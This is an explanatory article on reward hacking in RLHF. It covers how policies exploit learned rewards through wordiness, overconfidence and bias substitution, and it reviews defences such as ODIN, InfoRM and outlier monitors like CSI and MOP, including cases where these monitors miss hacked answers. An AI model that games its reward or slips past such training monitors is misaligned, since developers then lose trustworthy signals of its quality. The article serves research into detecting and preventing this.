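# Information-theoretic and disentangled reward models against reward hacking

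## How does a language model come to exploit a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a single score. The language model then trains to produce answers that score well. The score only estimates what people value, so with enough training a language model can raise it while the quality of its answers stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward overoptimization.

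The most common form of reward hacking in practice is wordiness, according to *ODIN* (2024), which proposes a reward model that scores length and quality separately. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a reward model that discards information irrelevant to human preferences, and other researchers combine several reward models into an ensemble. Learned rewards remain in use for open-ended tasks that no program can check, but *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, puts the stage that relies on one last, to shorten the time the model is trained on a score it can exploit.

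### The three stages

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. The resulting SFT model follows instructions, but good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

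Reward modelling begins with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model writing two or more answers to each prompt and annotators marking the one they prefer. To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the entries of the latent representation, a long vector in which the network has encoded the prompt and the answer together. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the vector has 4,096 entries.

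What ties the scores to the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer one answer to another according to the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

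$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

A reward model with this loss and no added defence is the standard reward model, the usual baseline in this literature.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model and writes answers to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that scored well. The policy $\pi$ maximises

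$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving its word probabilities away from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price. For a single answer the charge is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so an answer that the policy has made twice as likely costs $0.69\beta$.

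### Two answers and a length bonus

Suppose that the quality of an answer were a plain number, and that a reward model had learned to measure it correctly but also to add 0.5 for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its score is then a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people care about. Take two answers to the same prompt:

| | Quality | Length | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
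| Answer A | 3.0 | 200 tokens | 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0 |
| Answer B | 2.5 | 400 tokens | 2.5 + 2.0 = 4.5 |

A is the better answer, but B gets the higher score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives B a 62% chance of being preferred, since $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. If the score depended only on quality, that chance would be 38%.

If the policy pads A with 200 tokens of filler, the score rises from 4.0 to 5.0 while the quality stays at 3 at best. The policy could also gain that point by raising the quality from 3 to 4, but this is much harder and may be beyond its ability on many prompts. Padding works on nearly every prompt, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, so the policy learns to pad.

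A reward model can learn a bonus for length from its preference data. Length is often a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with human choices in the data without being what people value. In each of three public preference datasets that *Rufus-Air* compares, the preferred answers are longer on average than the rejected ones, by 1,055 tokens to 624 in Arena Human Preference, 439 to 373 in HelpSteer3 and 79 to 73 in HH-RLHF. Some of that extra length surely carries useful content, but minimising the Bradley-Terry loss does not require a network to separate the useful part from the rest.

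Pairs like A and B would correct the length bonus if annotators labeled enough of them. When an annotator chooses A, the reward model with the bonus has a loss of 0.97 on the pair, compared with 0.47 for a model that scores only quality, so training would shrink the bonus. But if the longer answer is also the better one in most of the data, few pairs have this effect.

### Why more data of the same kind need not help

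Suppose that in every pair in a dataset, the longer answer has 200 more tokens and a quality higher by 1. A reward equal to quality then gives a difference of 1 on every pair. Halving the proxy from the example also gives a difference of 1, half from quality and half from length. Both rewards therefore give the preferred answer a 73% chance on every pair and have exactly the same loss, and a million more such pairs would not distinguish them. But quality puts A ahead of B by 0.5, while the halved proxy puts B ahead by 0.25.

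The same problem also arises in real data, which are less tidy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Miao and colleagues start from the same observation. This ambiguity changes the policy when the reward model confuses length with quality, but part of it is harmless. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes neither the fit nor the resulting policy.

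Training then makes the problem worse because the policy moves away from answers like those the annotators compared. A reward model can be accurate on average over its data and still badly overrate some unusual answers, and maximising the score pushes the policy towards those answers. Liu and colleagues describe this as optimisation amplifying estimation error. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found experimentally that optimising a wrongly identified reward drove the policy off the reward's training distribution, where learned rewards were high and true rewards low.

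A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will train a policy well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on writing, a reward model's accuracy on data like its training data did not by itself predict how well it trained a policy. Some reward models saved partway through training produced better policies than the finished ones.

### Measuring the gap with a gold reward

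In ordinary RLHF, nobody can measure a policy's true quality directly, and having people grade it at every training step costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) avoided this problem by replacing the human annotators with a large reward model, a setup that later work has copied many times. This model's score, called the gold reward, defines true quality within the experiment.

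The gold model had 6 billion parameters. The policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher, producing 100,000 artificial comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth of these for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

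They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With either method the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

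$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose its form using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it at $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked higher and at a larger $d$.

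Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold reward mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy can keep favoring longer answers at lengths where they are no longer better. They had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Independent noise in the proxy would not explain the fall if the proxy equals the gold reward plus that noise and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for favorable noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it still rises. If the two variances are equal, it rises half as much on average.

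The simulation's gold model is itself a learned score, so the simulation does not capture the gap between annotators' labels and what people really want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than its flatness. They also derived a ceiling from an idealised model in which the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a number, not the function above):

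$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. With $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from a thousand to a million raises the part of the ceiling that depends on the data by 38%.

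New comparisons of the policy's latest answers can help because they cover the region into which training has moved the policy. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward if the constants stay the same from round to round. Their calculation is consistent with what developers do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process with regular updates to the preference data and the reward model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly collecting new human ratings and recalibrating the automatic judge as the policy shifted.

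### What the KL penalty buys and what it costs

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model, where the reward model's estimates are more reliable. At the optimum, the policy's probability for an answer is proportional to the SFT model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write A or B, leaving aside all other answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes B 148 times as often as A. With $\beta = 1$ the ratio is 1.65, and with $\beta = 5$ it is 1.1, so a large $\beta$ limits the damage. But if the reward had measured only quality, the optimal policy would have favoured A by the same ratios, and a large $\beta$ would have prevented nearly all of that improvement.

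In *ODIN*, a larger penalty kept responses from growing too long, but the policy ended up closer to the SFT model and did worse in comparisons against it. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping the training early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward with no measurable gain in gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

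How far the policy should be allowed to move depends partly on the data. In the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, the allowed distance $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A tighter limit leaves some of what the reward model learned from the comparisons unused, and a looser one risks reward hacking. They tested how the law depends on data using best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy. KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk. Reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar result, and Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

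The penalty also doesn't depend on why an answer scores well. An answer of 200 tokens with a quality of 3.5 would also get a proxy reward of 4.5. If the SFT model were as likely to write that answer as to write B, the penalty would discourage both equally.

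## Can the reward for length be separated from the reward for quality?

Developers can try to remove the length bonus from the reward instead of limiting how far the policy moves. Padding a response would then no longer raise its reward. The reward model in *ODIN* scores length and quality separately, and the policy trains only on the quality score.

### Two heads on one network

A standard reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the latent representation $h$. ODIN has two sets of weights, called heads, on the same representation:

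$$r_Q = W_Q\,h, \qquad r_L = W_L\,h$$

Both heads train on ordinary preference pairs, together with the network beneath them. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of their scores:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_Q(\text{chosen}) + r_L(\text{chosen}) - r_Q(\text{rejected}) - r_L(\text{rejected})\big)$$

On its own, this loss separates nothing. It depends only on $W_Q + W_L$, so every way of dividing the total between the heads fits the comparisons equally well. A second loss settles the division:

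$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's correlation with the token count is 1 and the quality head's is 0. Without the absolute value, training would push the quality head towards punishing length. In practice, the correlation is computed on each batch of training pairs, separately for the chosen and rejected answers.

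A third loss, $|W_Q W_L^{T}|$, pushes the two weight vectors towards orthogonality. When they are orthogonal, moving $h$ along the length head's weight vector doesn't change the quality score.

Setting $W_Q$ to zero would trivially satisfy much of this. The quality head would give every answer the same score, which correlates with nothing, and the length head could do all the ranking. To prevent that, the researchers apply weight normalisation, which represents a vector's direction and size separately, to both heads. They weight the length and orthogonality losses at 1 each and drop the length head before reinforcement learning.

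The method suits length because a program can count tokens. Any other feature would need its own measurement, and the quality head includes any part of the reward that the method hasn't separated out.

### What the quality head leaves out

Suppose ODIN splits the proxy reward from the two-answer example perfectly. The quality head gives A 3.0 and B 2.5, and the length head gives them 1.0 and 2.0. B still has the higher total, 4.5 to 4.0, so the model can still predict the choices of annotators who like long answers. But the policy receives only the quality score, so A now scores higher than B, and 200 tokens of filler add nothing to the reward.

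That works if quality and length are unrelated in the training data. Suppose instead that quality rises by 0.25 per 100 tokens on average, because longer answers tend to cover more. An accurate quality head's scores would then correlate with length, and the length loss would penalise them. One way to satisfy the loss is to subtract the trend from quality, which gives A 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 and B 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. A third answer, C, has 400 tokens and a quality of 3.4. It is better than A but scores only 3.4 − 1.0 = 2.4, so training pushes the policy towards A.

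ODIN therefore separates features that correlate with length from those that do not, but some of the features that correlate with length are useful content. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, place ODIN among targeted fixes that often work but may lack formal guarantees. They prove that a learner with a measure of the spurious feature can, under certain conditions, recover the factors behind an answer that are statistically independent of that feature. Independence is stricter than zero correlation, which rules out only a linear relationship. DIR, a later design, penalises mutual information instead of correlation for this reason. But requiring independence still excludes useful content that correlates with length.

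Ng and colleagues also consider the case where no such measure exists. Their proof then relies on differences between annotators, and it fails for a spurious feature that influences all of them, such as length if every annotator likes long answers.

### Accuracy and correlation

The researchers built ODIN and a standard reward model from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They trained both on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. *ODIN* reports these results on held-out pairs:

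| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy where annotators chose the longer answer | Accuracy where they chose the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, no orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Always picking the longer answer would match the annotators' choice in 66% of the test pairs. The standard reward model is only four points more accurate. ODIN is 0.9 points less accurate than the standard model, but it removes nearly all of the correlation between reward and length. Two rank correlations with length, which the training did not target, also fell to within 0.01 of zero.

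In the last column, where annotators chose the shorter answer, ODIN still disagrees with them more than half the time. The gap between the last two columns shrank only modestly, from 47.5 points to 37, even though the correlation between reward and length nearly vanished.

One possible reason is that the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1.0 and 1.5, while the answers to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.75 and 1.25. The correlation between score and length over all four answers is zero, yet within each prompt the answer with 100 more tokens scores 0.5 higher, the same bonus as in the original example.

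Since the Bradley-Terry loss ignores constants added to all the scores for a prompt, a network can remove the correlation between score and length pooled across prompts by lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that call for long ones. ODIN's length loss also allows this, because the chosen answers in a batch mostly belong to different prompts, as do the rejected ones. Such shifts do not help the policy, which responds to differences between answers to the same prompt. *ODIN* does not report the correlation within prompts, so how much of the improvement comes from these shifts is unknown.

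A reward model with no length bias could also score low in the last column. If longer answers are usually better, the pairs in which annotators chose the shorter one will include a large share of their mistakes, and an accurate model would disagree with those labels. The 45.4% is therefore a reason to doubt that the length bonus is gone, but not proof that it remains.

### Comparing policies of equal length

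A better test is what happens to the policy. The researchers trained policies from Vicuna-7B on 7,494 prompts with two algorithms, PPO and ReMax. ReMax is simpler and judges each sampled answer by how much its reward exceeds that of the answer the policy produces when it always picks the likeliest next word. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna-7B's own, seeing each pair in both orders. The win score is

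$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

so a policy that wins half its comparisons and loses 30% gets 70.

GPT-4 also tends to favour longer answers, so a high win score could come from padding. *ODIN* therefore plots the score against the average length of a policy's answers and compares the best score that each method reached at each length. This is sensible, but it favours methods with more training runs, because only the best runs count. Here it favoured the standard reward model, which had the larger search. With 300 prompts, a win score near 70 has a standard error of about 5 points, so small gaps between single policies are weak evidence of a real difference.

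With both algorithms, ODIN's best scores were higher than the standard reward model's at every average length of 210 tokens or more. Vicuna-7B's own answers average 220 tokens. The baseline runs included two common remedies for reward hacking, and the two-answer example shows what each does.

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. At 0.005 per token, it would cancel the example's bonus exactly and put A ahead of B by 3.0 to 2.5. But developers do not know the right amount, and the relation between reward and length can change as the policy's answers change. The penalty also cannot remove a bonus that is not linear in length. In the experiments, the researchers tried penalties from 0.000001 to 0.001 per token. The penalty improved on the plain reward with both algorithms, but by less than ODIN did. They ran fewer experiments with the penalty because they lacked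 computing power, and they compared the methods only at settings they had tried with all of them.

Reward clipping caps the reward at some value $c$. With $c = 4$, A, B and the padded version of A all score 4.0, so padding no longer raises the reward. The cap also removes the reward for improving these answers, since a 200-token answer with a quality of 4 would score 4.0 instead of 5.0. The right cap raised PPO's win score at lengths near Vicuna-7B's, but a cap of 1 hindered learning with ReMax. Making PPO's updates more conservative added about 2.5 points, which is within the noise of a single evaluation. The researchers found no simple rule for tuning all these settings together.

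Eight college students also compared answers from ODIN policies with those from policies trained with the standard reward model and a length penalty. In each comparison, the two policies had similar average lengths, between 230 and 260 tokens. The students preferred ODIN's answers in every comparison, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. This support is modest because each comparison used only 60 prompts and the students were instructed to value brevity and directness.

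Policies trained with ODIN still grew wordier at some settings. One in the comparison averaged 260 tokens, 40 more than the SFT model. It is hard to tell from averages whether the extra words were useful, but the students' preference at that length suggests that many were.

### Removing one bias can shift another

The strongest objection to ODIN is that reward models have many biases, so even if it removed the length bonus completely, the policy can exploit the others instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. For example, a policy under pressure to be brief may drop its hedges to save words, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

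They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of benchmark answers can reliably tell whether a correction has succeeded. This holds for accuracy, correlation and any other such score, even one that uses the true reward. In their proof, an answer has three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. Only quality matters. Going from the uncorrected to the corrected reward changes the average confidence and quality of the optimal policy's answers by

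$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho(\text{length, confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho(\text{length, quality})}{\beta}$$

where the correlations are those among the SFT model's answers and $\beta$ is the price of the KL penalty. If longer answers from the SFT model tend to be better, rewarding length had been raising quality as a side effect, and removing that reward lowers it. If they tend to be worse, quality rises. The benchmark answers reveal neither, because in the proof they come from elsewhere and their features are uncorrelated.

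Lamparth and colleagues change only the SFT model and get four different outcomes with the same benchmark scores. Quality rises in two of them, either with confidence unchanged (clean success) or with a shift in confidence (contaminated success). Quality falls in the other two, either with a shift in confidence (bias substitution) or without one (overcorrection). Their definition of a shift is broad enough to include the fall in confidence in the contaminated success, which many people would count as a further improvement.

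The theorem shows that benchmarks can mislead, but not how often. A companion theorem shows that measuring the trained policies is enough to identify the outcome, provided one knows how the correction changed the true reward and every other spurious feature. This is close to true by definition, since those changes define the outcomes. In practice, nobody has the true reward or a complete list of spurious features, so a test can only rule out substitution among the features it measures.

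To show substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a length penalty. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. They tried penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs of each:

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
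| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice. With the heavier penalty, the policy became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, but this did not show up on MMLU. Confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. How often the policy changed its answer when a user pushed back, a measure of sycophancy, did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy about where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

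It is less clear how far this carries over to ODIN. Before reinforcement learning, the model's answers averaged 192 tokens. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens, and the heavier penalty pushed answers well below their starting length. The researchers chose this fixed penalty without estimating the reward model's actual length bonus. The shift in confidence is also small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the experiment does not show that one led to the other. The lost accuracy may owe more to an excessive penalty than to substitution. With four runs, its 95% interval at the heavier penalty is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

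Their re-test of a published correction is more relevant to ODIN's headline number. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed estimating how reward changes with length and subtracting that trend from the finished reward model's scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models and used each to pick the best of several answers. On AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a larger correlation than before. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval got worse in two cases and better in two others. The pooled correlation can therefore be close to zero while a length bias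 remains among answers to the same prompt, where the selection happens, and the correction can even reverse that bias.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. They cite ODIN as an example of the kind of correction their analysis covers, but they did not retrain or re-test it. They found a setting in which true reward fell in five of the works, and ODIN is not one of these. None of the surveyed methods comes with the evidence needed to certify a clean success. Twelve works report better policies but did not measure the effects on other biases.

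*ODIN* also reports no measure of confidence or sycophancy, though it reports higher win scores and steady results on four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and a version of TruthfulQA, are multiple-choice, and steady scores on them may not mean that free-form accuracy held up. In the GRPO experiment, free-form accuracy fell while multiple-choice accuracy held up. All of *ODIN*'s policies also started from Vicuna-7B. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two SFT models of different origin, because the same reward model can succeed with one and fail with another.

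## Can a reward model be made to discard what does not predict preference?

ODIN can separate out only features that developers can measure, but many spurious features have no measure, and developers do not know about all of them. Miao and colleagues designed InfoRM for such features. It limits how much information the reward model can keep about an answer, so that details that do not help predict people's choices drop out.

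### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. It is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if the logarithm is natural. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

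In ODIN's test pairs, annotators chose the longer answer 66% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the two answers in a pair has one bit of uncertainty about which was chosen. Knowing which answer is longer reduces this to 0.925 bits, so length order provides 0.075 bits, or 0.052 nats, of information about the choice.

An information bottleneck is a representation $S$ of an input $X$ that training pushes to reveal as much as possible about a target $Y$ while keeping as little as possible of everything else. In InfoRM, $X$ is the text the reward model reads, $Y$ is the annotators' choice and $S$ is a short latent representation. The objective is to maximise

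$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

The second term is the information about the text that remains in $S$ once the choice is known. Here $\beta$ sets how heavily that information is penalized and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty.

Nobody can compute these terms directly for text, so Miao and colleagues work with bounds. They first replace $I(X;S \mid Y)$ with $I(X;S)$, the total information that $S$ holds about the text. This is never smaller, because

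$$I(X;S) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S \mid Y)$$

whenever $S$ depends on the choice only through the text. The replacement also puts a price on useful information, but this matters little. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new objective ranks representations exactly as the old one does with $\beta = 1/9$.

### The price of one coordinate

InfoRM's encoder is a language model with a new final layer. For each answer, the layer outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $v_i$ for every coordinate of $S$. The latent representation $s$ is a random draw from the normal distributions these describe, and a small network $g$ turns it into the reward. For each pair, training minimises

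$$-\log \sigma\big(g(s_{\text{chosen}}) - g(s_{\text{rejected}})\big) + \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_{\text{chosen}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Each KL term is the divergence of that answer's distribution from a standard normal:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + v_i - 1 - \ln v_i\right)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but it contains only noise. Moving its mean to 1 adds 0.5 nats, which raises the loss by 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$. Cutting the variance to 0.1 adds 0.7 nats even if the mean stays at 0. On average, the KL term is at least as large as the information that $S$ holds about an answer, so the penalty may overstate this information but never understates it.

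A feature therefore stays in $S$ only if its benefit to the predictions outweighs the penalty for the information it adds. Memorised quirks of individual training pairs are unlikely to meet this condition, because each one adds information but helps predict only a single pair.

### Simulations with flipped labels

Miao and colleagues tested the design with the gold-reward method. A model built on Vicuna-7B supplied the gold reward, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion. They trained the proxies on clean labels, then separately with 25% of the labels flipped.

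With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward fell late in training while the proxy reward kept rising, and the flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising with or without flipped labels. InfoRM also ended with a higher gold reward than the standard model at every proxy size, and its results held up better when the policy trained on prompts from a different dataset. A KL penalty helped the standard model up to a coefficient of 0.001, but larger coefficients reduced the final gold reward, and no setting matched InfoRM.

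These are good results, but randomly flipped labels are the easiest kind of error for a bottleneck to handle. They are unrelated to anything in the answers, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual pairs. A bias towards length or flattery is systematic, so a network can learn it from many pairs at once.

In experiments with real human comparisons, the best settings were 128 coordinates and $\beta = 0.1$. Both were the largest values the researchers tried, so higher values may work better. On held-out data like the training data, InfoRM was about as accurate as the standard reward model (73.7% against 73.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons). It did better on some unfamiliar benchmarks, including a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where it scored 46.9% against 40.6%.

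Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with the standard reward model on all 12 datasets checked. The researchers take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. However, length was fairly easy to filter out because it only weakly predicted preference in their training data, Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, where preferred answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones.

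### Hacked answers as outliers

InfoRM's latent representation may also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag a policy's answer as hacked if it was badly repetitive, refused a harmless request, or strayed far from the question. Most flagged answers lay far from the SFT model's answers in InfoRM's latent space, even when the policy was trained with a standard reward model, so InfoRM can be used to monitor training that uses a different reward.

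To turn this into a number, they defined the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). An algorithm called DBSCAN first groups the policy's answers into clusters $C_i$ in the latent space. For each cluster, $d_i$ is the distance from its centre to the nearest answer by the SFT model, and

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of answers in the cluster. If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8, it rises to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125.

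When a policy was trained with the standard reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared in the latent space at the same time. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

The index has practical weaknesses. Its value depends on how many answers are included. DBSCAN also leaves isolated points unclustered, and the published pseudocode treats them all as one cluster. Outliers on opposite sides of the SFT model's answers could then average out to a centre near those answers and look harmless.

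In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced the index with a test of each answer. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer lies from the average SFT answer, relative to how much SFT answers vary in each direction:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the SFT model's answers in the latent space. If those answers follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. In 128 dimensions its average is 128, and only 1% of SFT answers exceed about 168. Answers beyond this threshold count as outliers, and the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's answers that are outliers. A policy that still wrote like the SFT model would have a MOP of about 1%.

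With so many coordinates, a large change in one may not raise the total distance enough to be flagged. An answer six standard deviations from the mean in one independent direction and typical in the other 127 has a squared distance of about 127 + 36 = 163, which is below the threshold.

The same distance $D$ can also serve as a penalty during training, called IBL, so that the policy maximises $r - \gamma D$. The best $\gamma$ was 0.1, which subtracts 1.13 points of reward from a typical SFT answer in 128 dimensions and 1.30 from an answer at the threshold. Ordinary variation therefore lowers the reward only slightly, while an answer at a distance of 40 loses 4 points. Unlike the KL penalty, IBL does not penalise new wording that leaves the latent representation unchanged.

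The derivation of IBL starts from a cautious rule that scores each answer by the lowest reward consistent with the preference data. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the latent coordinates and that the compared answers come from the SFT model. Neither assumption holds exactly in the experiments, where a small network computes the reward and the comparisons come from a public dataset.

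Across four language models, InfoRM without IBL prevented the late decline in win rates, as judged by GPT-4, on helpfulness prompts. Some decline remained on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, and adding IBL largely removed it. On the harmlessness prompts with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the policy trained with IBL in 39% of comparisons and those of the policy trained without it in 16%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts the difference was smaller, 28% to 24%.

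The evidence for detection is narrower than the evidence for training. GPT-4 labeled the responses for reward hacking, and its instructions covered repetition, overcaution and irrelevance, but not flattery, confident errors or padding that stays on topic. IBL also lowers the distance that MOP measures, so it would lower MOP somewhat even if it didn't reduce hacking. A low MOP under IBL therefore needs to be supported by the win rates.

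A policy that learned a better way to answer could also produce outliers relative to the SFT model's answers, while a hacked answer in a familiar style could go undetected. MOP also works only in InfoRM's own latent space, since outliers in the standard model's space were often normal answers. And it can reflect only features that the bottleneck kept. If InfoRM had discarded length completely, a policy could pad its answers for a standard reward model without raising MOP.

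### Spurious features that predict the choice

Miao and colleagues describe InfoRM as removing information that is irrelevant to human preferences. But its only training signal is the annotators' choices, so "relevant" can only mean that a feature helps predict those choices. The bottleneck cannot separate spurious features that help predict them from genuine signs of quality.

Whether the ideal bottleneck keeps a feature depends on $\beta$ and on how well the feature predicts the choice. Consider, in isolation, a yes-or-no feature, such as which answer is longer, that matches the choice with probability $p$. However noisily $S$ records the feature, the information $S$ holds about the choice is at most $(2p-1)^2$ times the information it holds about the feature. If $\beta$ is above $(2p-1)^2$, the penalty for recording the feature always exceeds the gain in predicting the choice. If $\beta$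 is below it, the ideal bottleneck keeps at least a noisy record of the feature.

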